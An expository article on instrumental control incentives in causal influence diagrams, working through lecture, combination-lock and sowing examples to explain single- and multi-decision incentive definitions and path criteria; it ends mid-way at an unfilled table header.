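# Instrumental control incentives in decision problems with multiple decisions

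## Decision diagrams and what an incentive to control means

An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem. A decision-maker has one on a variable when its choice can change its expected utility (how well it will do, averaged over everything it does not know) by way of that variable. A shopkeeper whose prices affect the number of customers, and through it the takings, has such an incentive on the number of customers. The shopkeeper has no such incentive on the weather, even if rain reduces the takings, because prices do not affect the weather. The concept comes from decision analysis and the mathematics of cause and effect. AI safety researchers gave it its present form because they wanted to predict from a task alone what a capable system would try to influence, without knowing how the system works inside.

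For an agent that makes only one decision, the theory consists of a definition and a simple test on a diagram of the problem. The analysis is harder when the agent makes several decisions, because what it gains from one can depend on the others. For example, on a two-digit combination lock, the second digit makes no difference if the first is wrong.

### Drawing a decision problem

Decision analysts have drawn decision problems as graphs since the 1970s, and Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the method in "Influence Diagrams" (1984). An influence diagram consists of nodes connected by arrows that never form a cycle. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and chance nodes represent variables determined by the environment. Utility nodes hold numbers for how good the outcome is for the agent, which tries to maximize their expected sum. An arrow into a chance or utility node means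 that the node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. Arrows into a decision node are called information links and show what the agent observes before it chooses.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fitter. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on the user's tracker. An information link runs from the step count to the decision because the program can read the tracker. Physical activity has no information link to the decision because nothing measures it directly.

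A decision rule maps each thing the agent might observe at a decision to a choice, possibly a random one. A policy is the set of rules for all the agent's decisions, so with a single decision it consists of one rule. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility any policy can achieve.

For decades, people used these diagrams to make better decisions. Howard had asked in 1966 how much a piece of information is worth to someone about to make a choice. Ross Shachter, in 1986, and Matheson, in 1990, asked how much control over a variable would be worth. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead used the diagrams to predict how a machine learning system would behave, given its environment and the objective it was trained on.

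This kind of prediction requires a causal influence diagram, in which every arrow runs from cause to effect. In an ordinary influence diagram, only the consequences of decisions need a causal interpretation, and other arrows may represent only statistical associations.

### From the drawing to a model

A diagram contains no numbers. To calculate anything, a modeller has to add what Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model; Philip Dawid had proposed much the same object in 2002 under another name. Each chance and utility node receives a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and from its own noise term. The noise terms, which the papers write together as ε, are independent of one another, and their probability distribution supplies all the randomness in the model. Decision nodes have no functions until the agent supplies them by choosing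 a policy. The model is then an ordinary structural causal model of the type Judea Pearl developed, in which the values of the noise terms determine the value of every node.

Because all the randomness is in ε, we can hold ε fixed and work out what would happen if one thing were different. An intervention on a variable X replaces the function for X with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. We write $X_d$ for the value that X would take if an intervention set the decision to an alternative d.

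The definition of the incentive also requires the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, where U is the agent's total utility. Computing it takes two runs of the model with the same noise. The first run uses the alternative decision d and gives the value x that X takes. The second run uses the agent's actual decision but forces X to the value x, so everything that does not depend on X still follows from the actual decision. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility in the second run. In symbols, $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon)$ with $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$.

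In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the nested counterfactual more intuitively. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. The nested counterfactual is what happens when someone changes the first copy and leaves the second unchanged.

Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that quantities of this sort combine two incompatible settings of the same variable, so experiments can determine them only with assumptions that no experiment could test. This problem does not arise in a fully specified model, because the functions are known, but it does when someone tries to measure an incentive in the world.

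### A lecture, in person or online

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The format affects how many students attend. The lecturer cares about the students' performance on a test, which both format and attendance affect.

Suppose attendance is 80 if the lecture is in person and 50 if it is online. Suppose also that the test score is half the attendance, plus 20 if the lecture is online, perhaps because students can replay the difficult parts. The score is then 40 in person and 25 + 20 = 45 online, so the lecturer should go online.

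Now split the decision into its two copies. One copy sets attendance and the other sets whether the 20 points arrive.

| | No online bonus | Online bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance as if in person (80) | 40 | 60 |
| Attendance as if online (50) | 25 | 45 |

The lecturer can obtain only the 40 in the top left corner and the 45 in the bottom right. The other two entries are nested counterfactuals. The optimal decision yields 45. If attendance alone changed to what it would be under an in-person lecture, the score would be 60. Since 60 differs from 45, there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

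The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance even though the best decision lowers it. Going online loses 15 points through the empty seats and gains 20 through the recordings, for a net gain of 5. The incentive means that the decision's effect on attendance enters this calculation. Unlike the everyday word, the formal concept of an incentive doesn't imply a direction, so an optimal agent won't necessarily raise attendance or even hold it steady.

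### The definition

Carey and colleagues spell out all the conditions, under the shorter name "control incentive". In a model with a single decision, an incentive of this kind exists on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some set of observations pa that occurs with positive probability, and some alternative decision d, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

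The left side is the expected utility when the agent follows its optimal policy but X responds as if the agent had chosen d. The right side is the expected utility without this interference. Everitt and colleagues introduced the longer name in 2021 and stated the condition for one set of observations at a time. The lecturer observes nothing before deciding, so the two versions agree in that example. Statisticians who study mediation call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a particular intermediate variable.

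The condition must hold for *every* optimal policy, so a variable that matters under only some of them does not qualify. Suppose the lecturer could also hand out a full script, which brings the score to 45 whatever the attendance. This option ties with the online lecture for first place. If the lecturer hands out scripts, no change in attendance alters the score, so one optimal policy fails the condition and there is no incentive on attendance. If the script brought the score to only 44, handing it out would not be optimal, and the incentive would return. The definition thus picks out variables through which an agent's decision has to matter if the agent is to do as well as possible.

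An incentive to control attendance also requires that attendance affect the expected score. Suppose a full room raised the score in half the terms and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, and the lecturer couldn't tell in advance which kind of term was coming. Attendance would then affect every result but leave the expected score unchanged, so there would be no incentive.

The definition excludes side effects. Suppose an online lecture empties the university canteen. Every optimal policy in the original example would then reduce canteen takings, but takings have no effect on test scores, so the lecturer has no instrumental control incentive on them. Carey covers such changes with a separate concept, the impact incentive, and uses "intent" for influence that forms part of the reason for choosing one policy over another. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive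 has practical meaning only if the variable is not a proxy for another one. Here it may offer little reassurance, because canteen takings rise and fall with attendance, on which the lecturer does have an incentive.

### What the agent would like to control, and what it can

The older concept, value of control, starts from a different hypothetical. Shachter and David Heckerman described it in 2010 as the price worth paying to a wizard who can set the distribution of an uncertain variable as the decision-maker pleases. In the formal version, the agent chooses a policy and also a new function g for X. Value of control is positive if the best combination of the two beats the best policy on its own:

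$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_g].$$

Carey illustrates this with a coin. A player must guess how an unseen fair coin has landed and earns one unit for a correct guess, so the player's expected payoff is 0.5. If the player could also place the coin, they would earn one unit every time, so control of the coin is worth 0.5. But the guess does not affect how the coin lies, so the player has no instrumental control incentive on it.

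In 2019, Everitt and colleagues based their analysis on value of control. They renamed it the "intervention incentive", partly because they thought an agent should be said to have an incentive to *control* something only if it can influence it. A year later Carey and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, explained the problem with this concept. A chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not any move could bring that about, so the concept overstates the forces that shape the program's play.

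Student illness, which Carey and colleagues include in a larger version of the lecture example, shows the same gap. Suppose that influenza strikes in half of all terms and reduces attendance by 20 in either format. Each outbreak lowers the score by ten points, so the expected score falls by five, to 40 online and 35 in person. The lecturer would gain those five points if influenza were abolished. But in this model the lecture format doesn't affect whether students catch influenza, so influenza keeps the same value under any alternative decision, and the nested counterfactual equals the ordinary utility.

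At the level of diagrams, the newer concept picks out those variables with positive value of control that the agent can influence. If a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a chance or utility node, it also allows positive value of control there. In a particular model, however, the incentive can exist without positive value of control. Suppose the lecture example without influenza also has no 20-point bonus for going online, and attendance can only be 50 or 80. Teaching in person is then best, with a score of 40, and attendance is already at its better value. Controlling attendance directly could not raise the score, so the value of control is zero. The incentive remains because switching attendance to its online value would lower the score to 25. Value of control measures what the agent would gain from further power over a variable, and an agent that already makes full use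 of its power may have nothing more to gain.

### The path criterion

The definition requires a complete model, with every function and probability filled in. Modellers often lack this information and may know only which variables affect which others. For such cases, the 2020 and 2021 papers prove a criterion that needs only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision D allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from D through X to a utility node. X may itself be that utility node.

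In the lecture diagram, attendance lies on a path from the decision to the test score, which is at the end of the path. Illness also lies on a path to the score, but that path does not start from the decision. The larger example adds the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which the lecturer knows when deciding. The decision cannot affect the reviews, and they cannot affect the score, so the criterion excludes them.

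The first half of the proof covers diagrams without the path. In such a diagram, either no directed path leads from D to X or none leads from X to a utility node, because two such paths could be joined end to end. If no path leads from D to X, then X does not depend on the decision, directly or through other variables, so it takes the same value under d as under the actual choice. Forcing a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so $U_{X_d}$ equals U for every setting of the noise. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then X does not affect utility, and again $U_{X_d}$ equals U. In both cases the two expectations in the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. The argument does not assume that the policy is optimal, so it holds for any policy.

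For the other half, suppose the diagram contains the path. We need at least one model that fits the diagram and has the incentive. Let every variable take the value 0 or 1. Each node on the path after D copies the node before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. X and the utility node on the path then both equal D, so total utility equals the decision. Choosing 1 is the only optimal policy and yields a utility of 1. Now suppose X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, while the actual decision is still 1. X and every node after it on the path become 0, so utility falls to 0. Because changing X in this way affects utility, the model has an incentive on X.

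The diagram may contain other arrows, such as one directly from D to the utility node. These are not a problem, because an arrow only permits a dependence, and the modeller can choose a function without that dependence.

That freedom is also why the criterion is conclusive only when it rules an incentive out. If the path is missing, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive, but a path shows only that some model has it, perhaps not the one that describes the case at hand. If students attended online lectures as faithfully as lectures in person, the format would have no effect on attendance and the lecturer would have no incentive to control attendance, but someone who cautiously kept the arrow from format to attendance in the diagram would still find the path. The 2019 paper lists this tendency to overestimate incentives as a limitation. It also suggests that a theorem by Christopher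 Meek, on how rarely the effects along connected paths cancel out exactly, could probably be adapted to show that such false alarms are rare. Carey still considered the question open in 2024.

Even a theorem of that kind would not show how large an incentive is. If attendance in the lecture example contributed a thousandth of its value to the score instead of half, online lectures would remain optimal, and in-person attendance would improve on them by 0.03 points instead of 15. The diagram would be the same, and the incentive would still be present under the definition. Everitt and colleagues (2021) note that an analysis of structure alone cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

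The criterion also depends on the arrows being correct. In the simple example, the format determines attendance, so a careless modeller could write the score as 40 plus 5 for an online lecture and leave out the arrow from attendance to the score. The two models give identical probabilities for format, attendance and score whatever policy the lecturer adopts, so data from past lectures could not distinguish them. But only the original model has a path from format to score through attendance. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams with this structure to argue that their concept requires every arrow to be causal.

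### When there is a second decision

All of these results concern an agent that makes a single decision. Everitt and colleagues note that this setting is broader than it seems, because it includes supervised learning, and also sequential tasks if the choice of the entire policy is treated as one decision. The drawback of treating a policy this way, according to the post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, is that an incentive then belongs to the policy as a whole, and one can no longer say at which decision it arises. They also suggest holding all decisions but one to fixed rules and applying the single-decision analysis to the remaining one. But agents adapt, and a fixed rule for later decisions may stop making sense once the earlier decision changes.

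Suppose that the lecturer also writes the test. If the questions come only from the textbook, attendance has no effect on the score, and the choice of lecture format carries no incentive on attendance. If the questions come from what the lecturer said in the room, attendance does affect the score, and the choice of format carries an incentive on it. The single-decision definition requires its condition to hold under every optimal policy, which is clear when the policy consists of one decision rule. With two rules, the answer for the lecture format depends on which test one assumes the lecturer writes. Carey distinguishes four ways of extending the definition, according to what one assumes about the other decisions.

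## A combination lock with two digits

Carey introduces the four kinds of incentive with a combination lock. An agent makes two decisions, each a digit from 0 to 9, and each digit sets its own dial. Utility is 1 if the two dials match the combination (9, 9) and 0 otherwise. In the diagram, a path runs from each decision through its dial to the utility node.

If the first digit is 9, the best second digit is also 9, which opens the lock for a utility of 1. Utility would be 0 if the second dial alone took the state it would have under an 8, so the second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so all ten second digits are equally good. Changing the second dial leaves utility at 0, so the second decision has no such incentive.

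The lock, the diagram and the available digits are the same in both cases. Only the first digit differs, just as only the choice of test differed for the lecturer.

### Four kinds of incentive

Carey's definition reduces a problem with many decisions to a problem with one. The analyst starts with a policy for the whole problem, discards its rule at the decision of interest, and keeps its rules everywhere else. The other decisions then behave like chance nodes, because their rules fix how their values depend on what the agent observes. The single-decision definition can then be applied. The technique is older than the study of AI incentives, and Everitt and colleagues credit Shachter with a version in which the analyst fills in rules for the later decisions.

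In the reduced problem, a rule is optimal if it does as well as possible given the rules at the other decisions. With the first digit at 8, all ten second digits are optimal in this sense, although none opens the lock.

The result depends on which policies supply the rules for the other decisions. Carey considers either the optimal policies or all policies, and requires the incentive to appear either under all of them (A) or under at least one (E). This gives four kinds of incentive at a decision:

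- A-pre-optimal: the incentive appears whatever policy the other decisions follow.
- A-optimal: it appears whenever the other decisions follow an optimal policy.
- E-optimal: it appears when they follow at least one of the optimal policies.
- E-pre-optimal: it appears when they follow at least one policy, good or bad.

The optimal kinds suit an agent that has finished training, and the pre-optimal kinds also cover one that still makes mistakes. Carey compares the labels with E-Nash and A-Nash, two terms from the study of systems with several agents. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) defines E-Nash as the problem of deciding whether at least one Nash equilibrium of a game has a given property, and A-Nash as the problem of deciding whether all of them do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

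Only one pair of digits opens the lock, so every optimal policy sets the first digit to 9. The second decision's incentive on the second dial is therefore A-optimal, but it is not A-pre-optimal because it disappears under a policy that sets the first digit to 8. The two digits play symmetric roles, so the same holds for the first decision's incentive on the first dial.

### From the strongest kind to the weakest

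Carey proves that each kind on the list implies the next. An incentive that appears under every policy also appears under every optimal policy, because optimal policies are policies. An incentive that appears under every optimal policy appears under at least one, provided that an optimal policy exists. One always exists in these models, because the agent has finitely many deterministic policies, one of them must be best, and mixing policies at random only averages their results. An incentive that appears under at least one optimal policy appears under at least one policy, again because optimal policies are policies. The proof uses no facts about control, so it holds for any property that a single-decision problem might have.

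None of these implications works in reverse, and a few constructed variants of the lock show why.

Suppose first that each correct digit adds 1 to the total on its own. Setting the second dial to 9 then adds 1 whatever the first digit is, and any other setting would lose that 1. The incentive on the second dial appears even under foolish policies, so it is A-pre-optimal, whereas in the original lock it is only A-optimal.

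Now let the first decision be a choice between two doors, each with a prize worth 1 behind it. Door A opens only if the second digit is 9, and door B opens whatever the second digit is. The agent can do equally well by choosing door A and dialling 9 or by choosing door B and dialling any digit. The second digit affects the outcome only at door A, so the incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal. Someone who knew only that the agent was optimal could not tell whether it would need to control the second digit.

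If the prize behind door A is worth only 0.5, every optimal policy goes to door B and the dial is irrelevant. But an agent that went to door A by mistake would get 0.5 by dialling 9 and nothing otherwise. The incentive is therefore E-pre-optimal but not any of the stronger kinds.

| Incentive on the second dial at the second decision | A-pre-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
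| Each correct digit pays 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both digits must be correct | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Doors A and B both pay 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Door A pays 0.5, door B pays 1 | no | no | no | yes |

One possible explanation for these differences is whether the best second choice depends on the first. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, call this dependence strategic reliance, a term from Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. Decision A relies on decision B if some rule for A is optimal under one policy but stops being optimal when only B's rule changes. In the original lock, dialling 8 second is optimal if the first digit is 8 and a mistake if the first digit is 9, so the second decision relies on the first. When each correct digit earns a reward on its own, 9 is always best and there is no reliance.

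But the first decision can create or remove an incentive even when the second decision doesn't rely on the first. Suppose the agent types the second digit on a keypad, which also sets the dial. The first decision now determines whether the bolt reads the digit from the dial or directly from the keypad. Utility is 1 if the bolt reads a 9. Typing 9 is the only optimal choice under either setting, so the second decision doesn't rely on the first. Yet the dial affects utility only when the bolt reads it. An incentive depends on how a choice affects utility, and this can change while the best choice stays the same.

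### What the diagram can rule out

To classify the incentives in these variants, we had to know all the payoffs and find the optimal policies. With Carey's second proposition, we can sometimes rule out incentives from the diagram alone. We replace every decision except the one of interest with a chance node. If the resulting diagram has no directed path from the remaining decision through X to a utility node, then that decision has none of the four kinds of incentive on X.

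In the proof, fixing a policy's rules for the other decisions turns the problem into a single-decision model that fits the new diagram. Without a path, no such model has an incentive on X, so no policy can produce one. This rules out an E-pre-optimal incentive and therefore every other kind, since each implies an E-pre-optimal one.

Suppose someone cuts the cable between the second dial and the bolt, so that the lock checks only the first digit. There is then no path from the second dial to utility, so the second decision has no incentive on the dial under any policy, whether the agent is fully trained or still dialling at random. *MONA* (2025) describes a way of training agents to choose each action without regard to later rewards. It applies the same path criterion to a diagram with many actions, considering one action at a time to rule out incentives on later states.

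Checking for a path only involves following arrows, which can take far less effort than establishing an A-optimal incentive by direct calculation. The calculation may require a search like the one in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, where Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) study problems in which a decision-maker may not know what it saw or chose earlier. They prove that deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected utility is NP-complete, even when the diagram has no loops of any kind and no variable takes more than three values. This means that no known method is fast on every large case.

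When the path is present, we can conclude only that some model that fits the diagram has an E-pre-optimal incentive. As with one decision, the proof uses a model in which every node on the path copies the node before it. If another decision lies on the path, the agent can adopt copying as its rule there, but the proof doesn't establish whether an optimal agent would do so.

The lock provides an example if the second decision observes the first dial. A new path then runs from the first decision through the first dial, the second decision and the second dial to the utility node. One optimal policy is to dial 9 and then copy whatever the first dial shows. Under this policy, choosing 8 at the first decision would also set the second dial to 8, so the first decision carries an incentive on the second dial. Another optimal policy is to dial 9 both times, whatever the first dial shows. Under that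 policy, the second dial doesn't respond to the first decision, so there is no such incentive. Both policies open the lock, so the incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal.

### A first digit left to chance

Suppose the agent picks the first digit at random, choosing 9 with a probability *p* between 0 (certainly wrong) and 1 (certainly right), and then chooses the second digit without observing the first. Dialling 9 second opens the lock with probability *p*, for an expected utility of *p*. Any other setting of the second dial yields 0. The second dial's effect on expected utility is therefore *p*.

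If all ten first digits are equally likely, the effect is 0.1. If the lock had four digits and the agent picked the first three in this way, the effect of the last dial would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The incentive is present in all these cases, but an agent that learns from its results would need far more attempts to notice the smaller effect.

The incentive disappears only when *p* is exactly 0, so the A-pre-optimal condition fails only because of that case. An agent that occasionally tries every digit never has *p* = 0, so its second decision always carries an incentive. Likewise, in the two variants with doors, dialling 9 is strictly better than dialling anything else if the agent goes to door A with any positive probability, even when door A is the worse choice. The four kinds in the table differ only because of policies that completely exclude some first choice.

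If the agent sees the first digit before it chooses the second, the second dial is worth 1 after a 9 and 0 after any other digit. A 9 comes up with probability *p*, so the average is still *p*. Carey and colleagues count only observations that have positive probability. Without this condition, an agent that always dialled 8 first (*p* = 0) would have an incentive on the second dial because of a 9 that it never sees.

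### Two wrong digits

Suppose the agent has chosen 8 for both digits, and neither decision observes the other. With one digit fixed at 8, every choice of the other yields a utility of 0, so 8 is as good as any. Neither decision therefore has an incentive on its dial, even though changing both digits to 9 would raise utility from 0 to 1. The same is true of every pair without a 9, which is 81 of the 100 possible pairs. In another 18 pairs, exactly one digit is 9, and changing the other to 9 opens the lock.

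Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, distinguish local from global maxima. A rule is a local maximum if no other rule at the same decision does better while the rest of the policy stays fixed. A policy is a global maximum if no other policy does better. Here, the rule of choosing 8 is a local maximum at each decision, but the policy of choosing 8 at both is not a global maximum.

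This matters in practice because a standard way to solve such problems, called single policy updating, changes one rule at a time. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) describes the procedure, which replaces the rule at one decision with the best rule given the others, then moves on to another decision. The procedure stops when no single replacement can raise expected utility, so it can stop immediately if it starts at (8, 8).

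The game that Mauá and colleagues use to illustrate their diagrams contains a similar trap. Participants in separate rooms each decide whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing what the others have done. Removing a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and adding one to an urn that already holds two has no effect. The participants succeed if the urn ends up empty. Suppose there are two participants and the urn starts empty. They succeed if the first adds a ball and the second removes it. If the first removes and the second adds, the urn ends up with two balls. It would still hold two if only the first participant switched, and one if only the second did, so neither can succeed by switching alone.

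Game theorists describe such traps as equilibria within one player. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) considers a player who, at each point in the game, treats her choices at other points as fixed and plays the best action given them. A plan that is optimal from the start is always an equilibrium, but (8, 8) shows that an equilibrium need not be optimal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, call these equilibria "multiselves equilibria", since each choice responds to the others as if a different self had made them. If Carey's optimal kinds covered these equilibria as well as the optimal policies, the lock would no longer have an A-optimal incentive, because the incentive is present at (9, 9) and absent at (8, 8).

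An agent can escape the trap at (8, 8) by breaking ties at random. Every reply to an 8 is equally good, so the agent will eventually dial a 9, after which changing the other digit to 9 opens the lock. A trap that random tie-breaking can't escape needs a second prize. Suppose that a small drawer holds a prize worth 0.3 and opens whenever the second dial shows 0, whatever the first dial shows. An agent that dials 3 and then 0 gets 0.3. Changing the first digit makes no difference, and changing the second loses the drawer's prize. The second decision now has an incentive to control its dial, but because of the drawer rather than the lock. Choosing the first digit uniformly at random doesn't change this, because dialling 9 second is then worth 0.1 and dialling 0 is worth 0.3. Dialling 9 second is better only if the probability *p* that the first digit is 9 exceeds 0.3.

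An agent that sees the first digit can avoid this trap by planning backwards. The best rule for the second digit is to dial 9 after a 9 and 0 after anything else. If we treat this rule as a chance node, only the first decision remains, where a 9 leads to a utility of 1 and every other digit leads to 0.3. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that solving the last decision first and working back always finds an optimal policy if the agent remembers everything it knew and chose at earlier decisions.

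Even if the agent sees the first digit, its rule for the second must also be right for first digits it does not currently dial. An agent that dials 3 and follows the rule "dial 0 whatever comes first" never sees a 9 first, so a wrong response to 9 does not hurt it. But while it has that response, it has no reason to dial 9 first. Nilsson and Lauritzen's method chooses each rule as if all the choices at earlier decisions were equally likely, which gives the 9 enough weight to correct the response.

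### The whole policy as one decision

Instead of fixing the other decision rules, we can treat the choice of a complete policy as a single decision, an alternative that Everitt and colleagues also describe. If neither digit depends on the other, the lock then has one decision with 100 options, of which only (9, 9) is optimal. Setting either dial to the state it would have under (8, 8) reduces utility to 0, so the agent has an incentive on both dials. There are no other decisions to specify rules for, and the traps disappear because the agent can change both digits at once.

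The first thing lost by treating the whole policy as one decision is the location of the incentive. This hardly matters in the plain lock, because only the second digit moves the second dial. But if the second decision observes the first dial, both decisions can move the second dial. An agent that copies the first dial controls the second dial partly through its first decision, whereas an agent that always dials 9 does not. Under the single-decision treatment, both agents have an incentive on the second dial, and this difference disappears. A designer who wants to remove an incentive by altering one step of a process needs to know which step it comes from.

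The combined analysis also loses information about mistakes. The single-decision definition covers only optimal policies, so when door A is worth 0.5, the combined analysis shows no incentive on the dial, even though an agent already at door A would have one.

The number of options in the combined decision also grows quickly. If the agent sees the first digit before choosing the second, a rule for the second choice must specify a response to each of the ten possible first digits. There are 10¹⁰ such rules, so with ten choices for the first digit, the combined decision has 10¹¹ options instead of 100. Everitt and colleagues add that the method works only when a single agent makes all the decisions.

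On the other hand, analysing the decisions together can reveal an incentive that analysing them separately understates. Suppose that either correct digit is enough to draw the bolt, and that utility is 1 if the bolt is drawn. At (9, 9), changing one digit leaves the bolt drawn, so neither decision carries an incentive on the bolt. At (9, 3), the first decision does carry one. The incentive is therefore E-optimal but not A-optimal at each decision. If we treat the policy as one decision, the incentive is A-optimal, because every optimal policy includes at least one 9 and switching to (8, 8) would leave the door locked. Someone who examined the decisions separately and looked only for A-optimal incentives would conclude that the agent had none on the bolt, although drawing it is the only way to gain utility.

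Fixing the other rules ignores how an agent might adapt. Suppose door A is worth 1 and door B is worth 0.9. The agent goes to door A and dials 9. If the choice of door is fixed, the agent loses the full 1 when the dial is moved to 8. But an agent that knew the dial would show 8 would go to door B and lose only 0.1. Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision criterion only where nothing else adapts to the imagined change.

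Raising the prize behind door B widens the gap. With a prize of 0.999, the incentive on the dial is still A-optimal and its size with the door fixed is still 1, but an agent free to change its plan would lose only 0.001. With a prize of exactly 1, the two doors tie and the A-optimal incentive disappears.

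## Sowing now to harvest later

In the combination lock example, entering a digit is useful only because it helps open the lock. In many problems, an early choice also has value of its own, which the agent has to weigh against what the choice makes possible later. For example, a farmer who eats the seed grain has a meal today but no crop in the autumn.

### States, rewards and discounting

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The word "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities.

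Most work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, uses this model. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that every standard reinforcement learning problem implicitly contains a structural causal model. If so, the definitions of incentives apply to those problems too.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's total utility is

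$$U = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, and if γ is close to 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The value function $v^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards when the agent follows policy π.

In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw the smallest process of this kind with four nodes: a state S₁, an action A₁, the next state S₂ and a reward R₂. The agent observes S₁ and chooses A₁, which together determine S₂, and S₂ determines R₂. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on S₂ and R₂ but not on S₁, because A₁ comes too late to change S₁.

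For a problem with two decisions, we add a second action A₂ and a reward R₁ for the first action. The agent observes S₂ before choosing A₂, and R₂ now depends on both S₂ and A₂. Longer processes repeat this pattern. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses diagrams with three time steps, which are enough to show how the steps interact and still easy to read. Benthall and Lujan give the discount factor its own node, with an arrow to the later utility.

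Suppose an agent has a bare field and some grain. It can eat the grain for a reward of 1, or sow it for no immediate reward. At the next step, it can harvest the field or leave it idle. Harvesting a sown field gives a reward of 3. Harvesting a bare field or leaving either kind of field idle gives 0.

Eating the grain therefore gives a total utility of 1. Sowing and then harvesting gives 3γ, and sowing without harvesting gives 0. Sowing is the better choice when γ exceeds 1/3.

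### What the next state is worth

To find out whether the first decision carries an incentive on the field, we fix the rule for the second decision, as Carey's definition requires. Let S be the state of the field at the second step, and let v(s) be the expected later reward from state s under the fixed rule. Economists call this the continuation value. If the agent takes action a and the first reward is r(a), its expected utility is

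$$\mathbb{E}[U] = r(a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(S_a)].$$

In the nested counterfactual, the agent still takes action a but the field is in the state that an alternative action d would have produced. The first reward stays the same, and only the second term changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S_d}] = r(a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(S_d)].$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U] = \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[v(S_d)] - \mathbb{E}[v(S_a)]\big).$$

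So the first decision has an incentive on the next state if γ is above zero and some alternative action would lead to a different expected continuation value. If several first actions are tied for best, each must have such an alternative. The first reward is no longer in the formula because it helps determine which action is best, but not how much the field matters once the agent has chosen.

Being able to change the field's state does not by itself give the agent an incentive to control it. Suppose the agent can only choose between sowing wheat and sowing barley, and either crop is worth 3. The choice changes what grows in the field but not what the field is worth, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

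The formula also makes this incentive easier to measure than most, because the two incompatible settings of the first action appear in separate terms. We could estimate r(a) from trials in which the agent takes action a, and the later reward from trials in which it takes action d, as long as it follows the same rule afterwards in both. This works only if the state of the field does not affect the first reward and the first action affects later rewards only through the field.

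Benthall and Lujan describe a consumer who divides money between spending now and saving for a second period, in which spending everything is best. In their basic example, savings are the only link between the periods, so the continuation value of savings captures the first choice's whole effect on the second. In a variant, the consumer also forms habits, so the more they spend now, the less they enjoy a given amount of spending later. The state then has to include the habit as well as the savings, because the first choice affects the second period through both.

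With more steps the formula stays the same, except that v covers all later rewards under all the later rules. Suppose the crop takes n steps to ripen and γ is 0.9. Sowing is worth 3 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 1.05 for ten steps and 0.94 for eleven, so the agent stops sowing once the crop needs eleven steps. The incentive on the field remains if the agent would still harvest a sown field, because a sown field is then worth 0.94 more than a bare one, only slightly less than with ten steps.

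### Three discount factors

At γ = 0, the later reward does not count, so the first decision has no instrumental control incentive on the field, whatever the later rule is. This holds even though the diagram still has a path from the first action through the field to the second reward. Training that withholds credit for later steps has a similar effect, as *MONA* proves.

At γ = 0.5, sowing and harvesting gives a utility of 1.5, which is more than eating the grain gives, so every optimal policy sows the field and then harvests it. If the field were bare, as it would be if the agent had eaten the grain, utility would fall from 1.5 to 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the field under every optimal policy, which makes the incentive A-optimal. It is not A-pre-optimal, because the incentive disappears if the agent would leave a sown field unharvested.

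At γ = 0.2, sowing and harvesting gives only 0.6, so the agent eats the grain. Whether there is an incentive now depends on what the agent would do with a sown field. If it would harvest the field, finding the field sown after eating the grain would raise utility from 1 to 1.6, so the incentive is present. If it would leave the field idle, utility would stay at 1, so there is no incentive. Both policies are optimal because both earn 1, the most any policy can earn. The incentive is therefore E-optimal but not A-optimal.

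| Discount factor | Best first action | Gain from a sown field if the agent would harvest it | Gain if the agent would leave it idle | Strongest kind of incentive |
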